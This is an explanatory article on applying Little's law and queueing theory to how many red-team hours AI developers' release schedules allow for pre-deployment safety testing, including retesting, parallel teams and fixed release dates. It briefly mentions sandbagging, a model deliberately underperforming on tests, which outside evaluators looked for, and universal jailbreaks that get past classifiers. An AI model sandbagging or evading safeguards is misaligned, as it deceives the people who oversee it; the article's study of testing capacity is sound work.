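# Little's law and pre-deployment safety testing: how many red-team hours a release schedule can absorb

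## Little's law and a model's path to release

In pre-deployment safety testing, testers check an AI model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Dangerous capabilities might include skill at breaking into computer networks or planning work with pathogens. A safeguard is weak if a determined user can get around it with prompts. Testing takes skilled people and computing time, and developers have a limited supply of both. When models arrive faster than testers can finish with them, either the models wait or the tests get shorter.

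Little's law is the best-known result in operations research's theory of waiting lines. Under this law, the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which items arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. The items can be shoppers in a supermarket, patients in a hospital or AI models awaiting a safety verdict.

### From training to a release decision

A candidate is a version of a model that a developer submits for safety evaluation before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a path from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. Testing tends to cluster around the end of training. One developer whose rules appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) "typically" repeats its evaluations as a model nears or completes training, but sets no fixed frequency.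 Internal testers and any outside testers the developer invites get access to the candidate and report what they find.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends the safeguards a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).) The decision is often more complicated than yes or no. OpenAI's tests put GPT-5.5 in the framework's High category in April 2026, and the company released it with extra safeguards and a Trusted Access programme (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). OpenAI at first thought only that a later model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After gathering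 more evidence and running additional evaluations, it concluded that Astra did, which meant stronger safeguards under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

If testers find a fault that the developer wants fixed before release, engineers change the model or its safeguards and submit the new version for testing. Testing that version takes up the testers' time much as testing a new model would.

Some testing happens outside this path. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, well before there is a finished model to submit. Work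 like this can occupy the same testers even when no release is planned.

### Who does the testing

In red-teaming, skilled people act as attackers, trying to get harmful help from a model and adapting to its responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term narrowly, for detailed stress tests of safeguards that also supply data for building new evaluations. Others in the field commonly use it more broadly, to include the search for dangerous capabilities. A red-team hour is one hour of either kind of work by one skilled tester, and it is a convenient unit for measuring testing capacity.

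An automated test is a set of tasks that software presents and grades. Once built, it takes mostly computing time to run, and testers can run it unchanged on the next version. Repeated attempts also give a success rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at a cyberattack exercise called TLO, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. But a fixed test covers only what its designers thought to include. OpenAI acknowledges that static evaluations may miss expert judgement and real-world context, and it has brought in specialists to fill the gap. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts invented their own biological scenarios, tried them on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

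OpenAI invites outside evaluators, who bring their own methods, partly to protect against "self-confirmation". They tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception and offensive hacking, among other things. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so they could look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Some experiments are too big for outsiders to run. OpenAI itself tested how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight gpt-oss models by retraining them, and asked outside assessors to criticise its method. Their review took several weeks and changed the final procedure.

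The time such work needs is hard to set in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes between outside assessments that have a fixed length, those that have no scheduled end, and those that keep a continuous presence at the developer. The appropriate length depends partly on the evaluators' capacity. One review the paper mentions was planned for two days but took six. A fixed length makes the commitment predictable, but it also makes evaluators more likely to run out of time before they reach a confident conclusion.

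### The law and where it came from

Little's law needs three averages. The arrival rate, λ (the Greek letter lambda), is the average number of candidates submitted per week. The time in system, W, is the average number of weeks from a candidate's submission to its completed evaluation, waiting included. The number in system, L, is the average number of candidates waiting or under test. Then

L = λW.

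If a developer submits one candidate every two weeks, λ is 0.5 per week. If candidates spend an average of four weeks in the system, L is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so on average two candidates are between submission and a finished report.

People used the formula before anyone had proved it in general. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) traces it to a 1954 article by Cobham, who assumed it, and to a 1958 book by the physicist Philip Morse, who proved it for particular kinds of queue and invited readers to find out when it fails. John Little, who had been Morse's doctoral student, was teaching the book in Cleveland when a student, Sid Hess, asked how hard a general proof would be. Little said he guessed it shouldn't be too hard. He worked on the proof over summers in Nantucket, published it, and then left queueing theory for more than forty years. He tells this story in *Little's Law as Viewed on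 Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011).

*A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) proves the law for queues whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. *A Simple Proof of: L = λW* (Jewell, 1967) uses less mathematics, assuming that the system keeps emptying and starts afresh with the next arrival. Shaler Stidham showed in 1972, and more simply in 1974, that one can prove the law without probability by reasoning about a single record of arrivals and departures. If the long-run averages λ and W exist and are finite, then L exists and equals their product.

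### A proof by counting

The proof is short enough to do by hand for a period that begins and ends with no candidates present. Suppose four candidates pass through testing in eight weeks. Each 1 in the table marks one candidate-week, meaning a week that one candidate spent waiting or under test.

| | Wk 1 | Wk 2 | Wk 3 | Wk 4 | Wk 5 | Wk 6 | Wk 7 | Wk 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
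| Candidate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | | 4 |
| Candidate 2 | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 6 |
| Candidate 3 | | | | 1 | 1 | | | | 2 |
| Candidate 4 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Number present | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

The weekly totals in the bottom row sum to 16 candidate-weeks. Over eight weeks, that is an average of 2 candidates present, which is L. The candidate totals in the right-hand column also sum to 16, because they count the same 1s. Across four candidates, that is an average of 4 weeks each, which is W. Four candidates arrived in eight weeks, so λ is 0.5 per week, and L = λW becomes 2 = 0.5 × 4.

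Nothing depends on these particular numbers. Let n(t) be the number of candidates present at time t, and plot it as a line over a period of T weeks in which N candidates arrive. The area A under the line is the total of candidate-weeks. By definition L = A/T, λ = N/T and W = A/N, so

L = A/T = (N/T) × (A/N) = λW.

The area is both the number of candidates in the queue, added up over time, and the sum of their waits. Little spent a long time looking for a plain way to explain why this works, and settled on the observation that an item in a queue is also waiting.

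### What the law does not need, and what it does

The relationship holds whether the candidates arrive evenly spaced or all on one Monday, however long each test takes and however many teams are working. It also held when Candidate 3 overtook Candidate 2. Over a period that starts and ends empty, the law is exact even if conditions change throughout, which is why Little and Graves can apply it to a supermarket that fills and empties every day.

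It does need consistent units: candidates per week go with weeks, and multiplying them by a time in days gives nonsense.

Little's law also needs a defined system boundary. Little left the meaning of "system" open, as long as the arrivals, the count and the time all refer to the same one. Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, adds that all three must be averages over the same stream of items. This rule is easy to break when models are retested. Suppose a developer finishes one new model every four weeks, and every model fails its first evaluation, spends two weeks under repair, and passes the second time. Each evaluation takes four weeks. Counting evaluations, λ is 0.5 per week, W is 4 weeks, and an average of 2 models are in testing. Counting whole models from first submission to final approval, λ is 0.25, W is 10 and L is 2.5, which includes an average of 0.5 models under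 repair. Both results are correct, but multiplying 0.25 models a week by the four weeks of a single evaluation gives an average of 1, half the true load on the testers.

Models that skip testing raise a similar problem, and Little dealt with its general form in 1961. An analyst can either exclude them from the arrival rate or include them with zero time in the system, as long as W is the average over the same set of models.

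The last requirement is that the averages exist. A testing operation usually has candidates in progress when a quarter starts or ends, so some of their testing time falls outside the quarter's record. Over a long enough period this has a negligible effect, provided the queue is in a steady state, meaning that its long-run averages exist and no longer change. Over a short period, Little keeps the equation exact by counting the candidates already present as arrivals and counting only the time that falls inside the period. W then no longer measures the full time from submission to verdict, so a manager who reads it that way will think testing is quicker than it is.

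Items that enter and never leave cause more lasting errors in the law's estimates. Little and Graves imagine a shop that keeps 100 dolls in stock and sells two a week, so the law would give an average of 50 weeks on the shelf. But one replacement doll in ten has a mauve hat, and almost nobody buys those. After five years they fill about half the shop and keep getting older, while the other dolls sell in well under 50 weeks. The equivalent in safety testing is a failed candidate that nobody is repairing or has taken off the list.

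### A relation between averages, not a forecast

In practice, the law is used to calculate whichever of the three averages is hardest to measure. A developer that logs its submissions and counts every morning how many candidates are waiting or under test can work out W without timing any of them. The result describes the period already logged and does not predict future waits. As Little put it, "we are in the measurement business, not the forecasting business".

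A release manager cannot use Little's law to forecast how long a candidate will take with a given team and schedule, as an example adapted from Wolff shows. Suppose a full evaluation needs 320 red-team hours and the team supplies 160 a week, so each candidate occupies the whole team for two weeks. The gaps between arrivals alternate between one week and four, averaging two and a half weeks, so λ is 0.4 per week. A candidate that arrives after a four-week gap finds the team free and is done in two weeks. The next arrives a week later, waits a week for the team, and is done in three. W is therefore 2.5 weeks and L is 1. If the same candidates arrive evenly, two and a half weeks apart, none of them waits, so W falls to 2 weeks and L to 0.8. The team, the tests and the arrival rate are the same in both cases, and L = λW holds in both, but the average time in system is a quarter longer when the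 gaps are uneven.

Capacity and arrival rate determine how busy the team is. Applied to the test alone, without the queue in front of it, the law gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 candidates under test on average. Since the team tests one candidate at a time, it is busy 80 per cent of the time under either schedule. Calculating the waiting time requires a queue model, which adds assumptions about how irregular the arrivals and tests are. Little and Graves make the same point about a maternity ward. Five mothers a day staying 2.5 days each fill 12.5 beds on average, but a hospital with 13 beds would often have to turn someone away, and the law doesn't determine how many more beds it needs.

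Testers who take on fewer candidates at once won't necessarily finish each one sooner, although Little's law can seem to imply that they will. LeSS's *Queueing Theory*, a guide for large software projects, calls this inference a myth because the conditions behind it often fail in development work. A cap on the number of candidates in testing may only leave the rest waiting to be tested, in a queue that nobody counts.

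Fitting a queue model to a real developer would require the submission date of every candidate, including those never released, the length of each evaluation, the number of repeat passes and the hours testers had available. No developer appears to publish such a record. Outsiders have to ask even for the time between test results and release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that model reports state how long the relevant teams had to consider test results before deployment, and notes that in some past releases it was a few hours or days. A developer that met the standard would disclose that final interval, but not how long the candidate had queued beforehand or what it had queued behind. Any waiting time that a queue model gives for a real company therefore rests on assumed inputs.

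## How long candidates wait for one evaluation team

The simplest queue model treats the whole evaluation team as one server, like a shop with a single till. The whole team works together on one candidate at a time, in order of submission, and starts the next when that evaluation is complete.

Suppose a team has 15 testers who each work 40 hours a week, so its capacity, H, is 600 red-team hours a week. The developer submits a candidate every two weeks on average (λ = 0.5 per week) and wants results within four weeks of submission, to match a 20-business-day standard for pre-deployment testing.

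### When work arrives faster than the team can do it

If a full evaluation needs h red-team hours, it occupies the whole team for S = h/H weeks, which is the service time. An 800-hour evaluation takes 800/600, or 1.33 weeks. Candidates arrive at rate λ and each brings S weeks of work, so the share of the team's capacity in use is

ρ = λS = λh/H.

The team's utilisation is the share of time it is busy. With 800-hour evaluations, this is 0.5 × 1.33 = 0.67, or about two-thirds.

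Now suppose each evaluation takes 1,500 hours. On average, 750 hours of new work arrive each week and the team does 600, so the backlog grows by 150 hours a week. After a year the team is 7,800 hours behind, which is 13 weeks' work. The break-even point, ρ = 1, is H/λ = 600/0.5 = 1,200 hours per candidate for this team.

Even 1,200 hours is too many, even though the work then matches the team's capacity on average. If no candidate arrives for a couple of months, the team clears its queue and has nothing to test, and it can't save those idle hours for later. When three candidates then arrive in a fortnight, the team has no spare capacity to catch up. The average backlog therefore keeps growing, though more slowly than with 1,500-hour evaluations. TU Eindhoven's lecture notes on queueing give one exception, a system with no randomness, in which each candidate arrives just as the team finishes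 the last.

Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System* proves the general result with a recursion that Lindley published in 1952. A candidate's wait before its test starts equals the previous candidate's wait, plus the length of the previous candidate's test, minus the gap between the two arrivals, or zero if the result is negative. The test length minus the gap averages S − 1/λ. When ρ is below 1, this average is negative and waits settle into a stable pattern, but when ρ is above 1, the average is positive and waits grow without limit.

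The recursion also works on real dates in a spreadsheet. A developer with a log of its submissions and test lengths could replay last year with a larger team or longer tests, without assuming anything about randomness.

### Random arrivals and exponential tests

The usual starting point for calculating the average wait below full utilisation is a model called M/M/1. The 1 stands for one server and each M for "memoryless". Arrivals are memoryless if a candidate is equally likely to arrive on any day, whatever has happened before. Tests are memoryless if a test is equally likely to end tomorrow however long it has been running. Test lengths then follow an exponential distribution, in which most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. If the average is 800 hours, 63 per cent of tests take less than that and 5 per cent take more than 2,400 hours.

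The average time in system, W, takes only a few lines to derive, and TU Eindhoven does it as follows. A candidate that arrives at random finds the queue in its average state, with L candidates ahead of it. (This isn't true of arrivals in general. If customers arrive at one, three and five o'clock and each takes an hour to serve, every one of them finds the shop empty, although the server is busy half the time.) Each of the L candidates ahead needs another S weeks on average. That includes the one under test, because a memoryless test has the same expected time left however long ago it began. The new candidate then needs S weeks for its own test, so

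W = LS + S.

By Little's law L = λW, and putting that in gives W = λWS + S = ρW + S. Therefore

W = S/(1 − ρ).

The table applies the formula to the 600-hour team. Its last column is the share of candidates that take more than four weeks.

| Average hours per candidate (h) | Weeks per test (S) | Utilisation (ρ) | Average weeks in system (W) | Average number in system (L) | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
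| 300 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 480 | 0.8 | 40% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 5% |
| 600 | 1.0 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| 800 | 1.33 | 67% | 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 960 | 1.6 | 80% | 8 | 4 | 61% |
| 1,080 | 1.8 | 90% | 18 | 9 | 80% |
| 1,140 | 1.9 | 95% | 38 | 19 | 90% |
| 1,200 | 2.0 | 100% | no limit | no limit | |

Increasing each evaluation from 600 to 1,080 hours, or by 80 per cent, makes the average time a candidate spends waiting and being tested nine times as long. Delays also persist, because with 1,080-hour evaluations a team that starts work after a lull stays busy for 18 weeks on average before its queue next empties. TU Eindhoven's figures for 90 per cent utilisation imply that about one busy spell in twenty would last more than 72 weeks.

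### How many hours fit before the deadline

To find how many hours each candidate can have, set W equal to the deadline, D, and write S as h/H:

D = (h/H)/(1 − λh/H) = h/(H − λh).

Multiplying out gives DH − λDh = h, so

h = HD/(1 + λD).

With a four-week deadline, the team can spend 600 × 4/(1 + 0.5 × 4) = 2,400/3 = 800 hours on each candidate, or about 53 hours per tester.

Extending the deadline from four weeks to eight raises the limit only from 800 hours to 960, because candidates spend most of the extra time waiting behind others. With the four-week deadline, submitting half as many candidates raises the limit to 1,200 hours, and doubling the team raises it to 1,600.

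An average of four weeks still leaves a lot of candidates late. In the M/M/1 model the time in system is itself exponentially distributed, as TU Eindhoven shows, so the share of candidates that take longer than D is e^(−D/W). If W equals D, that share is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent, D/W has to be about 3, since e^(−3) is 0.05. The average candidate must then finish in a third of the time allowed, and the limit becomes

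h = HD/(3 + λD) = 2,400/5 = 480 hours.

The team can spend just under 1,200 hours per candidate before the backlog grows without limit. That limit falls to 800 hours if the average candidate is to finish in four weeks, and to about 480 if 95 per cent of candidates are to finish in that time.

At 480 hours, the team spends 60 per cent of its time without a candidate to test. This slack keeps the queue short, though it could look like overstaffing on a timesheet. The testers can use it to build new evaluations, provided they drop that work when a candidate arrives. If they can't drop it, the work should be counted in the utilisation figure.

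A developer with an important release might move it to the front of the queue. Suppose that one candidate in four is urgent, evaluations average 800 hours, and the team interrupts its current test when an urgent candidate arrives. Urgent candidates then take 1.6 weeks on average and the rest take 4.8, according to TU Eindhoven's formulas for priority queues. If the team finishes the current test first, the figures are 2.4 and 4.5 weeks. The average over all candidates is four weeks either way, because the time saved on urgent candidates is added to the others.

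### When tests are more or less alike

Assuming exponential test lengths simplifies the algebra, but safety evaluations need not follow that distribution. A developer might run the same programme on every candidate, or spend a few days on a small update and months on a new flagship model. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula covers both cases because it keeps the random arrivals but allows any distribution of test lengths, provided that one test's length doesn't depend on another's.

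The derivation in TU Eindhoven's account resembles the one for M/M/1. A new arrival first waits for the rest of the test in progress, if there is one, and then for every candidate already in the queue. Write Wq for the average wait before a test starts, Lq for the average number of candidates waiting, and R for the average time left on a test in progress. The team is busy a fraction ρ of the time, so

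Wq = ρR + LqS.

Little's law, applied to the waiting candidates alone, gives Lq = λWq, and hence Wq = ρR/(1 − ρ).

That leaves R. One might guess S/2, on the grounds that candidates arrive halfway through a test on average. This is right only if all tests are equally long. Otherwise an arrival is more likely to fall within a long test than a short one, simply because long tests take up more of the calendar. The correction depends on the coefficient of variation, Cs, which is the standard deviation of test lengths divided by their mean: R = S(1 + Cs²)/2. The full formula, as Technion gives it, is

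Wq = S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + Cs²)/2,

and W is Wq + S.

Exponentially distributed test times have a Cs of 1, so the last factor is 1 and the result is unchanged. If every evaluation takes exactly 800 hours, Cs is 0 and the wait halves, from 2.67 weeks to 1.33. The average time in system falls from 4 weeks to 2.7, and the share of candidates that miss the deadline falls from 37 per cent to about 17. Alternatively, the developer could keep the four-week average and give each candidate about 917 hours.

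Now suppose that nine candidates in ten are small updates needing 400 hours and the tenth is a new model needing 4,400. The average is still 800 hours, but Cs² is 2.25 and W rises to 5.7 weeks. The new models take up 55 per cent of the team's working time. A small update needs the team for less than five days but waits more than four weeks on average for its turn.

In testing, Cs measures how much evaluations vary in length, whether by plan or because of what the testers find. Open-ended investigations and reviews that overrun raise it. Fixed time limits lower it, which shortens the queue even if the average length stays the same. But under an 800-hour limit, a tester who finds something worrying at hour 790 may need much more than the remaining ten hours to follow it up.

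### When arrivals are uneven

Candidates don't have to arrive at random either. A company with a fixed release calendar might submit them at nearly regular intervals, while one that responds to competitors might submit several at once. Kingman's approximation handles these cases by adding a second coefficient of variation, Ca, for the gaps between arrivals:

Wq ≈ S × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (Ca² + Cs²)/2.

Technion calls this the Allen–Cunneen approximation. The three factors are the length of a test, how full the team is, and the irregularity of arrivals and tests together. Perfectly regular submissions have a Ca of 0 and random ones a Ca of 1. If the standard deviation of the gaps is twice their mean, Ca² is 4. With exponential tests averaging 800 hours, the average time in system is then about 8 weeks, compared with 4 for random arrivals and about 2.7 for regular ones. (An exact calculation for regular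 arrivals gives 2.3 weeks, so the approximation is slightly pessimistic there.)

Releasing candidates on a regular calendar can therefore shorten the queue about as much as standardising the tests. If release intervals and test lengths are both perfectly regular, no candidate waits, and each takes only the 1.33 weeks of its own test.

Technion describes the formula as an upper bound in general, which is too strong. Take two-week tests and gaps between arrivals that are either one week or four, with equal probability and in random order. The approximation gives an average wait of 1.44 weeks, but the true figure, from Lindley's recursion, is 1.62. Kingman did prove an upper bound, which Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling*, state as

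Wq ≤ λ(σa² + σs²)/(2(1 − ρ)),

where σa² and σs² are the variances of the gaps and the test lengths. For the same example the bound is 2.25 weeks. It can be loose for a team with time to spare. With random arrivals and exponential 800-hour tests it gives 4.3 weeks of waiting when the true average is 2.7, but with 1,140-hour tests it gives 38 and the true average is 36.

Kingman also proved in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* (1962) that, under certain conditions on the arrivals and tests, waiting times become exponentially distributed as ρ approaches 1. So for a team working near capacity, the rule that the average wait must be a third of the time allowed is a fair guide even if neither arrivals nor tests are memoryless.

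All these results depend on the assumption that the gaps are independent of one another. If the one-week and four-week gaps alternate strictly, as in the example adapted from Wolff, the average wait is half a week, less than a third of what it is when the same gaps come in random order, even though Ca is the same in both cases. Candidates that arrive in clusters also violate the assumption, but they wait longer than the formula predicts.

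### When a candidate has to come back

So far, each candidate has been tested once. Now suppose that a quarter of tests find a fault, which the developer fixes before the new version joins the back of the queue for another full test. Takács introduced this kind of model in *A Single-Server Queue with Feedback* (1963), with telephone traffic in mind. In his model, repairs are instantaneous and every test has the same chance of success, q, which is 0.75 here.

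A candidate is tested 1/q = 1.33 times on average, so the team receives 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 candidates a week, including returning ones. With exponentially distributed test times averaging 800 hours, the team's utilisation ρ rises from 67 to 89 per cent. The average number of candidates in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ) = 0.89/0.11 = 8. By Little's law, the average time from first submission to final approval is W = L/λ = 8/0.5 = 16 weeks. *Computing Customers Sojourn Times in Jackson Networks Distribution Functions and Moments* (Ferreira, 2021) gives a general equation for average total time that produces the same answer.

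Retesting adds a third to the team's work but makes the average candidate take four times as long, because the extra work cuts the team's slack from 33 per cent of its time to 11. Even a candidate that passes first time waits longer, because it queues behind versions that are there for the second or third time.

*Strategic Customer Behavior in an M/M/1 Feedback Queue* (Fackrell, Taylor and Wang, 2021) gives the condition for a stable queue, which is λS < q in the team's notation. The backlog now grows without limit at 900 hours per pass instead of 1,200. The limit for a four-week average falls in the same proportion, from 800 hours per pass to 600. If the team retests each fixed version immediately instead of sending it to the back of the queue, the 95 per cent limit falls from 480 hours to 360.

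Retesting fixed versions at once, instead of sending them to the back of the queue, leaves the average total time at 16 weeks but makes it more predictable. By Ferreira's variance formula, the standard deviation falls from about 19 weeks to 16. Fackrell and colleagues point out that a customer may arrive to find nobody waiting, fail, and rejoin a queue that has since filled up. By their formula, a candidate that arrives when the team is idle can expect to take 2.2 weeks in all, allowing for the chance of failure, while one that joins behind eight others can expect to take 16.

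The paper mainly studies customers who look at the queue and decide whether to join it. In testing, this would mean developers holding back a model when the testers are busy. Letting customers give up after a failed service makes them more willing to join, and for some parameter values it leaves them worse off on average.

The 16-week average leaves out repair time, but including it makes little difference. If each repair takes two weeks, the average rises by two-thirds of a week, because there is only one repair for every three candidates. The length of the retest matters much more. If a retest takes half as long as a first test and the team does it immediately, the average falls to 6.7 weeks, which is still well over the deadline. A developer can shorten retests this much only if the testers can tell which results the fix might have changed, and a change to a model's weights could affect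 any of them.

### Several teams instead of one

In the single-server model, all 15 testers work on one candidate and finish it 15 times as fast as one tester would. Testers can attack a safeguard in parallel, but adding testers doesn't speed up an experiment in which each step depends on the last result. A developer might therefore prefer to split the staff and test several candidates at once.

Suppose that two half-teams of 300 hours a week share one queue, and each takes the next candidate when it is free. An 800-hour evaluation then lasts 2.67 weeks. TU Eindhoven's M/M/c formulas, which model several identical servers, give an average wait of 2.1 weeks, compared with 2.7 for the single team. But each evaluation takes longer, so the average time in the system rises from 4 weeks to 4.8. With three teams of 200 hours a week, it is 5.8 weeks. If each candidate had one tester to itself, an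 average evaluation would take 20 weeks even without a queue.

If the half-teams had separate queues instead of a shared one, and each received half the candidates, the average would be 8 weeks, because one half-team could be idle while candidates waited for the other.

Exact formulas for parallel teams assume that test lengths are exponentially distributed. For other distributions, Technion multiplies the M/M/c wait by the same factor, (Ca² + Cs²)/2. If all evaluations take 800 hours and arrivals are random, two half-teams with a shared queue would need about 3.7 weeks, just inside the deadline. Li and Goldberg proved the first simple guaranteed bound for several servers analogous to Kingman's, solving a problem that had been open for more than fifty years.

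Specialists complicate matters further. A biologist who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work may have no idea how to attack a computer network, and the reverse is just as likely. Assume, then, that half the testers cover biology and half cyber security, that every candidate needs 400 hours from each group, and that its evaluation is complete when both have finished. Queueing theorists call this a fork–join queue. Each group on its own is an M/M/1 queue with a utilisation of 67 per cent and an average of four weeks. The candidate, however, has to wait for whichever group finishes last. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Approximations and Bounds for (n, k) Fork-Join Queues*, give the formula for two groups, where T₁ is the average time in one of them:

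T₂ = T₁ × (12 − ρ)/8.

This comes to 5.7 weeks. To get back to a four-week average, the developer would have to cut the evaluation from 800 hours to about 700. Nobody has found an exact formula for three or more groups, but the approximation Wang and colleagues recommend gives about 6.6 weeks if the team splits evenly into three.

An even split is also the best case. Say biology needs 480 of the 800 hours and still has half the staff. The biologists are then busy 80 per cent of the time and take 8 weeks on average, so the whole evaluation takes at least that long. The cyber security testers are busy 53 per cent of the time and finish in 2.3 weeks, but they cannot help with the biology work. *Flexible Queueing Architectures* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2015) explains that when servers cannot stand in for one another, each queue has to be stable by itself. With this division of labour, the biology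 backlog grows without limit at 1,000 hours per candidate, although the team as a whole could absorb nearly 1,200.

Tsitsiklis and Xu had call centres and data centres in mind, where full flexibility is often too expensive or beyond what staff can learn. They proved that in a very large system, modest overlap, where each type of job can go to a few of the servers, can provide most of the benefit of complete flexibility. Fifteen testers are too few for that theorem to apply, but a little overlap would help them too. The biologists in the example are 60 hours short each week, which is the work of one and a half testers. If that much of the cyber security group's time could go to biology, both groups would return to 67 per cent utilisation and the average evaluation would take about 5.7 weeks.

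## The case for keeping the release date and shortening tests

In the queue models so far, a candidate stays with the testers until its evaluation is complete, however long that takes. A developer can instead announce a release date, perhaps to match a competitor's, and have the testers do what they can before then.

### What a fixed date does to the queue

The testing window, w, is the calendar time between the testers' first access to a candidate and its planned release. If the release date is fixed, every candidate leaves testing after w weeks, even if its tests are unfinished, so no queue builds up. Overload then leads to missed testing instead of longer waits, so a manager can't detect it by checking waiting times.

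The team in the earlier example has 600 hours a week and now receives a candidate every two weeks, each needing 1,500 hours of evaluation. Without a deadline, the team falls 7,800 hours behind in a year. With fixed dates, each candidate gets at most 1,200 of its 1,500 hours. The missing 300 hours per candidate add up to 7,800 over the year's 26 candidates, the same as the backlog.

The hours each candidate gets depend on whether the windows overlap. Suppose candidates arrive evenly, 1/λ weeks apart. If the window is no longer than that gap, each candidate has the whole team for w weeks and gets Hw hours. If the window is longer, the next candidate arrives before the current one leaves, and they have to share. The team is then busy all the time. Over T weeks it supplies HT hours to λT candidates, which is H/λ each. Therefore

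hours per candidate = the smaller of Hw and H/λ.

| Testing window (w) | Average number of open windows (λw) | Hours per candidate | Team capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working days | 0.3 | 360 | 30% |
| 1 week | 0.5 | 600 | 50% |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 1,200 | 100% |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 1,200 | 100% |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 1,200 | 100% |

The second column applies Little's law, with w as the time in system. In a four-week window, two candidates are open at any moment and each gets half the team's time, or 300 hours a week. Over four weeks that comes to 1,200 hours, the same as in a two-week window. Once windows overlap, lengthening them gives each candidate more days but no more tester hours. Only a larger team or fewer candidates can increase the hours each one gets.

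When candidates arrived at random, the team could not spend 1,200 hours on each one because the backlog grew without limit. It can do so here because the candidates are evenly spaced and the testers stop at the deadline, whether or not they have finished.

### Longer access and expert hours

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) compare short and long windows for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expects adequate staffing, they assume that staffing is the same for both windows, "so that longer access corresponds to more expert hours". The 20-business-day standard in the worked example comes from the same code.

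The assumption is correct for a team with one candidate, but only partly correct for the team in the example. Extending access from one week to 20 business days quadruples the calendar time but only doubles the hours, and all of the gain comes from the second week. To keep staffing per candidate constant, the team would need more testers as the number of open windows grows. Spending 600 hours a week on every candidate throughout a four-week window would take 1,200 hours a week, or 30 testers instead of 15.

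A developer may not notice that its tests overlap with those of other developers. Suppose three companies each send the same outside evaluators one candidate every six weeks, evenly staggered, and each test window lasts four weeks. Each company has a two-week break between its own windows, so it might expect the evaluators' full attention. But the evaluators receive a candidate every two weeks and have two open at a time.

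Extra days can still be useful without extra hours. A retraining experiment may run unattended for a week, and engineers need time to fix a fault before anyone can check the fix. But Charnock and colleagues also point out that the model may change so much over a 20-business-day window that the evaluators have tested something different from what the developer releases.

### Why a shorter test might be enough

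Testers usually find the easy faults first. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing red-teaming methods to find obvious vulnerabilities and get a rough idea of what a model can do. In that time, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build software around the model to bring out its abilities, or repeat tests that failed.

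A developer might accept shorter tests because each additional hour adds less to the chance of finding a given fault. Suppose testers have an even chance of finding a certain kind of fault in any 300 hours of work. They will then find it 75 per cent of the time in 600 hours and 94 per cent of the time in 1,200. The second 600 hours add only 19 percentage points, and another 1,200 would add about 6.

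The same calculation gives a different result for a fault that testers have an even chance of finding in 3,000 hours. They find it 13 per cent of the time in 600 hours and 24 per cent in 1,200, so the second 600 hours add nearly as much to the chance of finding it as the first. Diminishing returns are a good argument for short tests only if the faults that take longest to find are also the least harmful, and there's no general reason to expect that.

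Advocates of keeping the date can reply that testing continues after release. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. Slower monitors review conversations afterwards. Outsiders can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards. When somebody finds one, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks. One method is to have a language model write many variations on the attack and train a classifier on them.

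This helps with faults in safeguards, since many more people will probe a released model than worked on the test team. It helps less with a dangerous capability that nobody knows about, because the classifiers block only what their designers anticipated. The slower monitors can't stop a harmful conversation while it is happening. If the developer has released the model's weights publicly, it can't repair the downloaded copies.

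### OpenAI's answer in April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). One current tester called the cut "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

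OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, Outsource Accelerator reported. The company also defended testing checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is finished, saying they were nearly identical to the final models. It said no standard required fine-tuning, in which testers retrain a model to see how dangerous it could become, and that the company followed best practices and documented them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*).

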